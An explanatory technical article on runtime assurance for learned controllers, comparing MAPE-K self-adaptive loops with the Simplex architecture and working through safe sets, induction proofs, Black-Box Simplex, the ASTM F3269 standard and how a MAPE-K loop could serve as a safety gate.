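# MAPE-K as a runtime-assurance wrapper around learned controllers

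## MAPE-K and Simplex, two ways to supervise a running system

MAPE-K is a design for software that manages other software. A feedback loop monitors a running system, analyses its condition, plans a change and executes it. All four steps share a store of knowledge, the K in the name. The design comes from IBM's research on data centres and business software in the early 2000s, and it is still a standard model in research on self-adaptive systems.

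The Simplex architecture is some years older than MAPE-K and comes from control engineering. It lets an unproven controller run a machine for as long as a simpler, trusted controller could still take over in time. Engineers now use the general name "runtime assurance" for this practice of keeping a running system safe by checking an unverified controller's commands and replacing them when necessary.

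MAPE-K and Simplex both put a supervisor beside a working system, but they were designed to solve different problems. The difference starts to matter when the supervised system is a controller that keeps learning.

### IBM's self-managing computers

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) traces the programme to a manifesto IBM released in 2001 about a looming crisis of software complexity. Some applications ran to tens of millions of lines of code, firms were connecting them to one another and to the internet, and installing, tuning and repairing them was becoming more than administrators could handle. Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, named the proposed remedy after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Autonomic computing would similarly let system administrators state goals and leave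 the details to the machines.

In Kephart and Chess's scheme, a self-managing system consists of many elements, each with two parts. The managed element does the ordinary work and could be a printer, a database or a large legacy program. The autonomic manager watches it and changes it. Later writers mostly call these the managed system and the managing system, and Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, distinguishes them by their concerns. For example, a network of battery-powered sensors that collects readings is a managed system, and the managing system keeps the energy used to collect them as low as possible.

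Kephart and Chess showed the four steps in a diagram but wrote little about each. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the fuller account that the field now uses. The monitor tracks the managed system and its surroundings and updates the shared knowledge. The analyser uses that knowledge to determine whether the system needs to change and, if it does, compares the alternative configurations. The planner picks the best of these according to the goals people have set, and works out the actions needed to reach it from the current configuration. The executor carries out those actions. For example, in a cloud service with a varying load, the monitor records rising traffic, the analyser predicts that response times will soon increase, the planner decides to add two servers, and the executor starts them.

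The worked example in Kephart and Chess is an accounting system that upgrades itself by installing five new software modules. Minutes later, regression testers (programs that check whether new software still gives the right results) find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version. In the accompanying illustration, the two versions agree on two amounts and differ by $1,000 on a third. After the system reverts, a component called the problem determiner looks up which modules depend on which, reads the log files and infers which of the three modules is at fault. It then sends a ticket to a human developer, who repairs the module for a later upgrade.

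The example contains every part of the loop: the tests, the judgement that something is wrong, the decision to go back, the reinstallation, and the map of dependencies as shared knowledge. But the example is forgiving, because the new modules produced wrong figures for a few minutes and an accounts department can correct those. If a chemical plant had spent those minutes with the wrong valve open, reinstalling last week's software would not undo the effects.

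### Simplex and the fear of upgrades

Simplex grew out of factory managers' fear of changing their own software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a better way to run a production process and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The change needed only simple alterations to the control logic, but the technician who wrote the original code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to try again.

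The standard defence against computer failure was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority's output, but that did not help here. Sha and colleagues described what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers improve a minority of the copies, the unchanged majority outvotes them. If they improve a majority and the new version has a bug, its faulty output wins the vote and the system fails.

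Sha and colleagues addressed this by monitoring the plant, which is the physical system being controlled. Two controllers may issue different commands and work differently inside, as long as both keep the plant within stated limits. The limits covered the plant's state and each controller's inputs and outputs, but deliberately excluded the controllers' internal state so that engineers could freely swap in new programs. That exclusion is also why someone would consider using a neural network as a controller in the same framework.

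Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing, and they restated its purpose that August in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*: to change control software safely while the system runs. Lui Sha then drew out the general principle in a 2001 article. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides that shares the article's title, describes three components:

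- A high-performance controller normally runs the plant. It may use techniques that are difficult to verify, and Foo's example is neural networks.
- A fallback controller, plain and well understood, gives up performance for stability.
- Decision logic acts as a gate on the path to the actuators, the motors and valves that move things. It hands control to the fallback before the plant leaves the region in which the fallback can still steady it.

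Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains why this works with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can prove nothing about a fast one. The programmer can still build a system that uses the fast program and always sorts correctly. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, then quickly checks that the result is in order. If a timer expires before the fast program finishes, or the list comes back out of order, the slow program sorts it instead. The guarantee holds for any fast program, and Sha adds that it would also hold for a person sorting the items by hand.

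Physical control is harder because often nobody can tell whether a given command is correct. Sha's gate therefore rejects only commands that might lead to instability and gives all the others "the benefit of doubt". In the Boeing 777, a practical example, the normal controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for that aircraft, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

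In early demonstrations of Simplex, Sha and colleagues balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing upright on a moving cart, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, inserting any bugs they liked. They reported that the audience's code could improve the control but not degrade it. A later version, Telelab, took submissions over the web. These demonstrations are decent evidence that the design copes with arbitrary mistakes in the untrusted program on a small machine with thoroughly understood physics, but they are not evidence about other kinds of failure. Crenshaw (2008) notes in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, that a corrupt sensor could have brought the early pendulum down and Simplex could not have prevented it.

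### Controllers that change after deployment

A learned controller is a component trained from data that proposes commands and whose behaviour nobody has verified. One example is a neural network that steers a drone. Training adjusts the network's many numerical weights until it steers well on the training examples, but an inspector cannot review those weights line by line as they could a set of rules.

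A learned controller may keep changing after it is deployed. The most obvious way is online learning, which Gheibi and colleagues define as updating the model at each step as data arrive in sequence. A drone that learns this way lands with a different controller from the one it had at takeoff. The manufacturer may also release a new version trained on fresh data. Even a network with fixed weights can change its behavior if it has an internal memory, because the same sensor reading can then produce different commands after different histories.

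All of this undermines verification before use. A proof or test campaign applies to one program with one set of weights, so after a thousand small updates the old certificate no longer covers the program the aircraft carries. An engineer could in principle verify the controller together with its learning rule for every possible stream of data, but that is a far larger task than verifying a fixed network, which is already hard. Internal memory causes a milder version of this problem because the program stays fixed, but the proof has to cover every history that could have filled the memory.

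Opaque adaptation is change of this kind that the supervising system can neither inspect nor predict. An update that arrives as a labelled package is not opaque, because someone can hold it back and test it. Sha and colleagues had a routine for this. The new unit starts up, receives live data and computes commands, which the system monitors but does not use. Once the new unit's output has settled, the system switches the old unit off and the new one on. Kephart and Chess proposed something similar, with new elements running beside established and trusted ones. A controller that learns continuously gives no such opportunity, because every learning step is an unannounced upgrade. Only the Simplex gate still applies, which keeps checking after the switch.

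*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explicitly extends Simplex from upgrades to learning. It places a neural controller on the untrusted side of a Simplex system and adds a module that adapts the controller during operation. The designers control that adaptation. The harder case, considered here, is a learned controller whose adaptation the supervisor does not observe.

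Can a separate monitor and fallback controller keep the harm from such a controller within stated bounds? The bounds must hold however the controller changes, because the supervisor has no forecast of those changes. The question assumes that the plant still behaves as its engineers modelled it. Damage to the machine is a different problem. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics, and that the original Simplex design may then not work.

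Limiting the harm a controller can do is also a much smaller goal than making the controller good. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole must still be safe. A dose limit makes it safe without improving the patient's judgment about when to press. Similarly, a gate and a fallback may work perfectly while a drone hovers in place without delivering its parcel. Phan and colleagues note that in traditional Simplex, the fallback stays in control forever once it has taken over. Crenshaw describes the simple controller in one Simplex prototype, a model submarine, as robust with "lousy performance".

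The learned controller also may not settle down if left alone. Kephart and Chess wrote that there are "no guarantees of convergence" when several learning elements adapt to one another, and researchers had already observed instabilities. Even if the gate never fails, the controller behind it could get steadily worse, and the only outward sign might be that the fallback takes over more often.

### Separating functions and separating trust

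MAPE-K divides a system by function into a managed system that does the work and a managing system that looks after how well the work goes. The usual definitions do not require the managing system to be simpler, better tested or harder to corrupt than the managed one, or even require four separate components. Gheibi and colleagues and Mahdavi Hezavehi both stress that MAPE-K is a reference model, which describes functions and how they interact, and that designers may map these functions onto components however they like.

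Trust rarely comes up because MAPE-K loops are ordinarily used to improve a service. Mahdavi Hezavehi found that most methods for choosing an adaptation account for its estimated benefit, some also account for its cost, and few account for risk. Gheibi and colleagues reviewed 109 studies that combine machine learning with MAPE-K loops. In those designs, the supervisor (the managing system) is the part that learns, most often to update its rules for adaptation.

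Kephart and Chess did not expect even the division by function to last. They thought that as managers grew more sophisticated, the distinction between manager and managed element might become merely conceptual or "melt away", leaving integrated elements "with few constraints on their internal structure". People who wanted to relieve administrators of drudgery could welcome this change, but it would remove the restraint that others hope the manager will place on the managed element.

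Simplex treats only the verified parts of a system as trusted and protects them from the rest. In the 1995 version, where a module had a trusted safety unit, the ordinary controllers could communicate only with one another and with that unit. The unit handled all other communication, perhaps including the connections to physical devices. Sha and colleagues called this a necessary condition for locking a controller into a safe state. They also suggested giving the safety unit higher priority, because a faulty program can use so much processor time that the trusted one never runs. Sha later listed such conditions among the properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the architecture around it, and the simple component runs on time.

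Engineers outside computing had come to a similar view. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian regulation requires a nuclear power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and as isolated from them as possible.

Dividing a system by trust limits where Simplex can be used. Crenshaw holds that it applies only where designers can separate the minimal set of features that keeps a system safe from features that would be nice to have, and calls the architecture "useless" where they can't.

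A designer can make the two divisions coincide by building the managing system out of trusted parts and routing every command through it, but MAPE-K does not require this. A system with a monitor, an analyser, a planner, an executor and a store of knowledge satisfies the definition of MAPE-K even if its learned controller shares memory with the managing system, can overwrite the stored knowledge, and drives the motors directly while the monitor records the results a moment later.

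## What a runtime-assurance guarantee proves

Sha's sorting system could check a finished list before anyone used it. A gate in front of a motor has to judge each command before its effects are known, because any harm may come seconds later. For example, a car can be well short of a wall but already going too fast to stop. To prove that a gate keeps a machine safe, engineers therefore have to distinguish states in which no harm has occurred yet from those in which harm can still be prevented.

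### The constraint set and the safe set

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, gives the usual definitions. The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the system does next. For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed. A safety rule is an inequality on the state, such as "the distance to the wall is at least zero", and the constraint set contains every state that satisfies all the rules at this moment.

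The constraint set includes some states from which a violation is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart. If they are slightly farther apart than that but closing too fast for either to turn away, they still satisfy the constraint but will soon violate it.

A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set and runs under that controller stays in the set forever. A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies entirely inside the constraint set. It therefore excludes states that satisfy the constraints now but from which the system would later violate them. In a Simplex system the controller is the fallback, so whether a state is safe depends on how the fallback acts as well as on the state itself.

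A set is control invariant if some controller could keep the system inside it within the actuators' limits, even if nobody has built that controller. The largest control invariant set within the constraint set is the viability kernel, and no fallback can guarantee safety from a larger set of states. A backup set is a small safe set that engineers can identify from common sense, such as the states in which a car is parked, an aircraft is flying in a clear circle, or a spacecraft is coasting on an orbit that never meets its neighbour's.

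A car approaching a wall, which Hobbs and colleagues also use, shows all of this with very little algebra. Let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it, and suppose the car can speed up or slow down by at most 1 unit of speed per second. Full braking from speed v takes v seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/2 before it stops. It can stop in time if that distance is no more than d, which gives the condition

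v² ≤ 2d.

At 8 units from the wall, the highest safe speed is 4. A car at speed 3 needs 4.5 units to stop, which leaves 3.5 to spare. A car at speed 5 needs 12.5 units, so even at full braking it hits the wall after two seconds, still moving at speed 3. While they are 8 units away, both cars are in the constraint set because neither has hit anything, but only the slower one is in the safe set.

This is the safe set for a fallback that brakes with full force. It is also the viability kernel, since no controller can brake harder. A fallback that used only half the braking force would need v² ≤ d. The car at distance 8 and speed 3 would then be outside the safe set, because 9 is more than 8, even though the road, the car and the brakes are the same as before.

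### The proof by induction

At each control step, the gate reads the plant's state and the proposed command, then uses a model of the plant to calculate the state that the command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the gate passes the command. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

Suppose the gate checks once a second, and the car is 8 units from the wall with speed 3. If the learned controller proposes full acceleration, the car would reach distance 4.5 at speed 4. The gate would reject this command because the speed squared, 16, is more than twice the distance, 9. If the controller proposes coasting instead, the car would reach distance 5 at speed 3, and the gate would pass the command because 9 is less than 10. If the controller then proposes coasting again, the car would reach distance 2 at speed 3, so the gate rejects the command and the fallback brakes. The gate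 rejects each further proposal to coast until the car stops half a unit from the wall.

The general proof takes three steps:

1. The system starts in the safe set.
2. Suppose it is in the safe set now. If the gate passes the proposed command, the next state is in the safe set, because the gate checked exactly that. If the gate rejects the command, the fallback acts, and the next state is again in the safe set, because the safe set is forward invariant under the fallback.
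3. So the system is in the safe set at every later step. The safe set lies inside the constraint set, so the system never breaks a rule.

This argument does not depend on whether the commands come from a neural network, a pilot or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller, which makes the design interesting for a controller that changes by itself. This also explains why Simplex has remained in use as learned controllers have spread. Complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts "remains out of reach", according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which bases its own runtime layer on Simplex.

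The proof covers only the moments when the gate checks. Suppose the car is 0.02 units from the wall at speed 0.2, exactly on the edge of the safe set, and the learned controller proposes to brake at half strength for one second. After that second the car would be 0.07 units from the wall and moving away from it, so the gate allows the command. But at half strength the car needs 0.04 units to stop and has only 0.02, so it hits the wall between two checks that both pass. Hobbs and colleagues note the same problem with simulated trajectories, which a computer can examine only at separate points in time, and suggest finer time steps or a slightly tighter constraint set.

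### Five premises

The proof is short because its premises carry most of the load. Apart from starting the system in the safe set, which is usually easy (the car begins parked), engineers have to secure five things:

1. The gate knows the state and the model of the plant well enough. It calculates the next state from both, and an error in either can make it pass a command that leads out of the safe set.
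2. The fallback works from every state in the safe set. If there is one state from which it fails, the learned controller may at some point steer the system there.
3. Commands reach the actuators only through the gate, and the gate acts in time. The proof assumes that the command the gate chose is the command the motors carried out during that step.
4. The gate and the fallback stay as the engineers verified them. The induction runs over all future steps and applies the same check at each one.
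5. The constraint set captures the harm that people care about. A car that brakes hard for a wall obeys the rule about the wall, and a lorry may still run into it from behind.

"Well enough" in the first premise means that engineers have a limit on how wrong the model can be. The gate calculates every next state that is possible within that limit and passes the command only if all of them are safe. If the car's brakes might deliver anything from 80 to 100 percent of their nominal force, the safe set shrinks to v² ≤ 1.6d, and the highest safe speed at distance 8 falls from 4 to about 3.6. The guarantee holds for errors within the limit but not for larger ones. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it.

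### A reversed inequality

Some gates check only the remaining margin, not the proposed command, and call the fallback when the margin runs low. In the wall example, the margin is h = 2d − v², which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

Hobbs and colleagues print this rule with the inequality reversed. Their formula applies the fallback when h ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number. Programmed literally, it would make the fallback brake at distance 8 and speed 3, where the margin is 7, and would give the learned controller the car at distance 4.6 and speed 3, where the margin is only 0.2. The tutorial's next sentence describes the fallback as acting near the boundary, so the inequality should read h ≤ ε. The companion condition for simulated trajectories has the same error. It describes a safe trajectory, and the fallback should engage when that condition fails. These errors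 do not affect the theory. The inequality has the right direction in the tutorial's step-by-step algorithms and in the switching rule in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021).

The threshold ε must also be large enough. If the gate doesn't take the command into account, ε has to cover the margin that the controller's worst possible command could use up before the next check. At speed 3, with ten checks a second, full acceleration for one interval uses up 1.22 units of margin, so a threshold of 1 would be too small even with the inequality in the right direction.

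### Computing the safe set beforehand or simulating the fallback

The condition v² ≤ 2d is an explicit formula for a safe set, which engineers worked out in advance. Checking it takes almost no computing time, but finding such a formula is hard because the known methods do not scale well to complicated machines and can produce sets much smaller than the largest possible one. A small safe set is still safe, but it makes the gate interfere unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe this as the main limit on Simplex, because how permissive the system can be depends on how tight the fallback's certified region is. They analyse several fallbacks at design time, then assemble a safe region to suit the circumstances while a mobile robot is running. In their tests, this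 kept the robot safe under injected faults while a network trained to imitate demonstrations steered it.

The alternative is to define the safe set implicitly, by simulating the fallback. The gate simulates the proposed command for one step, then the fallback for many steps. It passes the command if every simulated state satisfies the rules and the last one lies in a backup set. The simulation covers only a finite time, so the backup set is needed to make the guarantee hold indefinitely.

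In the wall example, the backup set could be all states in which the car stands still or moves away. When the learned controller proposes to coast from distance 8 at speed 3, the gate simulates one second of coasting and three seconds of full braking. The simulated car stops half a unit short of the wall, so the gate passes the command. With this method, the designer doesn't need to derive v² ≤ 2d. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives, also uses this kind of simulation.

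Simulation is also easier to adapt to change. When a new obstacle appears, engineers can add it to the simulation, whereas they would have to recalculate an explicit safe set. But the gate has to run the simulation at every step, and model errors grow with the length of the simulation. Engineers can shorten it by computing a larger backup set beforehand, so in practice the difference between the two methods is a matter of degree.

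### Switching and correcting

A Simplex gate chooses between two commands, and the change can be abrupt. If the learned controller keeps driving the system towards the edge of the safe set, the gate may switch back and forth many times a second. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out actuators. One remedy is to latch the switch so that the fallback keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition.

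Another remedy is a safety filter, which corrects the proposed command instead of replacing it. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the proposal among those that satisfy a safety condition. This condition, known as a barrier constraint, limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit falls to zero as the margin runs out. In the simplest version, the margin's rate of decrease may not exceed its current value.

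The wall example shows the difference. If u is the commanded acceleration, between −1 and 1, the margin falls at the rate 2v(1 + u), so the filter requires

2v(1 + u) ≤ 2d − v².

At distance 8 and speed 3, this becomes 6(1 + u) ≤ 7, so u can be at most 1/6. If the learned controller proposes full acceleration, the filter sends an acceleration of 1/6, whereas the once-a-second switching gate would brake fully. At distance 5 and the same speed, u can be at most −5/6, nearly full braking. On the edge of the safe set, the filter and the fallback give the same command.

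A filter with an explicit safe set searches all possible commands for a safe one, so it needs no fallback as long as a safe command exists and the solver finds it in time. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback in case the solver returns no command.

Dunlap and colleagues compared the four combinations in simulations of one spacecraft docking with another. They used a conventional controller that headed aggressively for the target without accounting for the speed limits, which became stricter as the spacecraft approached. They averaged computing time over 100 simulations.

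| Filter | Work at each step | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, switching | Evaluate a formula | 1.00 |
| Explicit, correcting | Solve an optimisation problem | 3.25 |
| Implicit, switching | Simulate the fallback | 11.31 |
| Implicit, correcting | Simulate the fallback and solve an optimisation problem | 13.33 |

All four filters enforced the limits, but the implicit switching filter chattered. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit sets where engineers can find them, switching where processors are slow, and correction for operational use where the computer can handle it. The test was easier because, by their calculation, the thrusters were strong enough to make the whole constraint set safe. They therefore didn't have to find a safe set inside it, which is the hardest part of the job.

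Designers can also combine correction and switching. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, report on neural-network controllers for satellites that must satisfy 14 safety constraints at once. They used correction for most of the constraints and switching for those that do not fit the barrier form, such as a limit on total fuel. They also found that networks trained with the filter in place came to rely on it to take over in riskier states, unless the training penalised interventions. The safety proof still holds for a network that does this, but the filter is then controlling the satellite in those states.

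### Black-Box Simplex

Ordinary Simplex requires a proof beforehand that the fallback works from every state in the safe set. That proof takes a line of algebra for a car and a wall, but nobody may know how to write one for a dozen robots crossing one another's paths. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines that computers control). In their design, the fallback may be unverified and even wrong, because the gate always holds a complete plan that it has already checked.

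Each step of the system runs as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback builds a candidate plan, a sequence of commands that begins with that proposal and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The gate checks the plan against a model of the plant. It accepts the plan only if the system would obey every rule throughout, and would go on doing so if the last command were repeated for ever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the gate rejects the plan, or cannot finish checking in time, it keeps the stored one.
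4. The gate sends the first command of the stored plan to the actuators and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the gate keeps it and repeats it.

When the car is 8 units from the wall and moving at speed 3, the learned controller proposes to coast. The fallback supplies the plan "coast, brake, brake, brake, then hold still", which ends half a unit from the wall. The gate stores this plan and the car coasts. A second later the controller proposes to coast again. Every plan that begins with coasting now hits the wall, so the gate rejects the proposal and carries out the stored plan's next command, which is to brake.

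The safety proof is again by induction. The initial stored plan is safe forever, the gate replaces it only with another plan that is safe forever, and carrying out the first command of such a plan leaves a remainder that is also safe forever. Neither controller has to be correct. The second premise now requires only one safe plan at the start, but the design relies more heavily on the model and the gate's own check.

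A gate that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It shows that the learned controller's commands always get through under three demanding conditions: each command leaves some permanently safe plan available, the fallback finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan. A weak fallback doesn't make the system unsafe, but it can cause the gate to block safe commands.

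Their first test used simulated robots spaced around a circle of radius 10, each heading for the opposite side. They counted any separation under 1.7 units as a collision. Both controllers planned by numerical optimisation, which they cut short to make the controllers unreliable. With seven robots, the fallback produced an unsafe plan at step 11, and the stored plan took the robots safely out of the circle. With twelve robots, the gate rejected ten plans, all the robots reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724.

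Mehmood and colleagues also measured how long the gate's calculations take when it allows for uncertainty. In the seven-robot case, assuming bounded errors in the robots' positions and velocities, the gate took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop to calculate every state the robots might reach. It took about 2 milliseconds when they added small disturbances at every step.

The theorem assumes a correct gate, but the gate used for the robots is not quite correct. At the end of a plan the robots coast in straight lines, and the gate treats two of them as permanently safe if those lines never cross. Two robots can still come within 1.7 units of each other on such lines. For example, if two robots move in the same direction on parallel lines one unit apart, and the faster one starts three units behind, it will pass the slower one at a distance of one unit. Nothing like this happened in the reported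 runs, where the robots were mostly fanning outwards.

The second test used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft flying at 807 feet per second towards the centre of a circle. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as the fallback. These networks advise on turns for two aircraft at a time, and the researchers extended them to larger groups. The initial stored plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles indefinitely. The gate required a separation of 1,500 feet.

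With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them all at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both approaches were safe, but the networks alone made needlessly wide detours, with a smallest separation of 5,342 feet against 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex maintained a separation of 1,500.5 feet. The aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

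The final check was sounder in this test. The gate required the distance between every pair of aircraft to have been growing for several seconds, and once two aircraft flying straight at constant speed start to move apart, they continue to do so.

These are good demonstrations that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system. They are weaker evidence about real aircraft, because the model that checked the plans also simulated the aircraft, so the first premise held by construction. The check may also be too slow. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a computer that simulates fifteen aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. If the check were too slow, the gate would fall back on its stored plan, so the system would stay safe but seldom use the learned controller's plans. Faster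 software could fix this, since the researchers used ordinary Python code on a laptop.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), published by the standards body ASTM International. ASTM lists this edition as active. It replaced *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The committee wrote the current edition with unmanned aircraft in mind, but it may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems.

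ASTM calls the untrusted part the complex function, which can be any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance. Four trusted components surround it. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor determines which function should be in control, a switch gives that function control, and a recovery function is the fallback.

The mandatory requirements match the five premises fairly well. For knowledge of the state, the input manager must check that all data are consistent with known models of behaviour and report the data's accuracy and delay. The recovery function must have its output ready when it is selected and must keep the system within the predefined bounds. The switch must take instructions only from the safety monitor, and exactly one source may supply the output at any time. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to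 the end of the recovery. They must also detect and handle failures of the trusted components, and define bounds that keep the aircraft in a safe state.

ASTM's nearest equivalent to the safe set is "coverage", the conditions in which at least one recovery function demonstrably works and at least one monitor demonstrably detects trouble. Designers must ensure that the system operates only in those conditions. This is looser than forward invariance because ASTM asks for enough evidence to satisfy a safety assessment, which need not be a mathematical proof.

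Designers are also advised, but not required, to prevent chattering, keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, choose adequate safety margins, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn against treating it as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. That confidence matters even though the controller plays no part in the proof, because a bad controller keeps the system at the edge of the safe set, where a slightly wrong model or a slightly late gate does the most damage.

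The ASTM committee considered controllers that change. ASTM allows manufacturers to upgrade the complex function after certification with as little recertification as possible, and a non-binding appendix deals with a neural network that adapts an unmanned aircraft's flight control. The standard's coverage is weakest for the third and fourth premises. ASTM places the integration of hardware and software outside the standard's scope, and it recommends but does not require the partitioning that protects the gate from a faulty controller.

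## Turning a MAPE-K loop into a safety gate

A MAPE-K loop already watches a system and changes it, so it seems a natural place for a Simplex gate. Published work contains the pieces of such a design, but apparently no paper compares the two architectures part by part. The mapping between them is therefore an inference from their definitions and the proof by induction, and nobody has tested it as a whole. In this mapping, each part of the loop keeps its name but has a narrower job.

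### The five parts of the loop

The monitor in an ordinary loop may collect data from anywhere. For example, *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a drone whose loop monitors the messages between the drone's own software components. If one of those components is a faulty learned controller, the loop may be working from figures that the controller got wrong. The monitor in a gate has to estimate the plant's state from sensors whose readings the learned controller cannot alter, and engineers need a limit on the estimate's error and age. For the car approaching a wall, the monitor might output "distance 8, speed 3, both correct to within 0.1, measured less than a tenth of a second ago".

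An ordinary analyser compares the system's condition with its goals, which may conflict. *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021) lists trading off requirements as characteristic of MAPE loops. A gate can't trade safety against speed, so its analyser applies a fixed yes-or-no test of whether a proposed command would leave the plant in the safe set. The test needs that command as an input, which an ordinary analyser may never receive, and it has to run at every control step. It should also return "no" when one of its assumptions fails, for example when a sensor stops reporting. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the Simplex layer likewise allows high-performance behaviour only while the supporting assumptions hold.

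Planning shrinks the most, because a gate needs a response that has already been prepared or checked, whereas MAPE-K sets no limit on how long an ordinary planner may search. Classic Simplex has only one fallback, so there is nothing to plan, and in Black-Box Simplex the gate continues with its stored plan. The planner has a choice only if engineers have prepared several fallbacks, as Jäger and colleagues did. In three reported runs, their robot stayed within 1 metre of its path, and the fallbacks took over about once per run, never for longer than 1.05 seconds. But when they moved from simulation to a physical robot, they had to adjust how far ahead the system predicted, because their model was missing some of the robot's dynamics.

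*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes a similar framework, AC-ROS, which its developers demonstrated on a small four-wheeled vehicle. Its loop carries a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its use. The monitor checks the evidence, and the analyser determines whether the argument still holds. If it doesn't, the loop selects another operating mode from a predefined list. AC-ROS therefore has the fixed test and the prepared responses, but it changes the vehicle's mode and does not check each command.

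In an ordinary loop, the executor applies changes such as a new parameter or an extra server, and between changes the managed system sends its commands straight to the actuators. In a gate, the executor controls the only path to the actuators and forwards one approved command at each step. If the loop crashes, an ordinary managed system keeps running unsupervised, but actuators behind a gate receive no commands, so engineers must decide in advance what the actuators will do. Stopping may suit a delivery robot but not an aircraft. The handover needs the same care, because Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) write in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that a system's requirements must hold "before, during, and after adaptation".

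The shared knowledge in an ordinary loop typically includes models of the managed system, its environment and its goals, which the loop updates as it runs. MAPE-K doesn't specify which components may write to them. In a safety gate, the safe set, the plant model and the list of fallbacks should be read-only during operation. The state estimate, the timers and any stored plan have to change, but only the trusted parts may change them. One wrong number can defeat the gate. Changing the test from v² ≤ 2d to v² ≤ 4d, for example, would pass a car at distance 8 and speed 5, which can no longer stop before the wall. A flawed model can also cause errors in every part that shares it, and a loop that revises its models by learning is no longer the loop that engineers verified.

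Gheibi and colleagues mention merging analysis and planning into one component. A gate with a single fallback nearly does this, because one comparison determines the outcome of both steps.

### Beside the control path or in it

Most MAPE-K loops sit beside the control path. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, a drone's loop can switch the route-planning and obstacle-avoidance components on and off, for instance to abandon the mission and return to the starting point. The loop also keeps risk values for various hazards in its knowledge, and its planner uses them to decide when to switch.

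Suppose the route planner on such a drone commands full speed towards a building. The command goes to the motors, and the loop deactivates the planner only after detecting the message or the drone's acceleration. That stops the next command but not the one already sent, so whether the drone misses the building depends on how long the loop took. A gate would have tested the command before the motors received it.

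A loop beside the command path may also depend on the supervised software to carry out changes. Diemert and Weber note that the managed system must provide interfaces through which the managing system can change it. In their example, a parcel robot's pavement-locating software might listen for network requests to switch configuration. Software that has crashed, or has changed in a way nobody predicted, may not act on such a request. A gate doesn't need the controller to respond, because it can stop forwarding the controller's commands.

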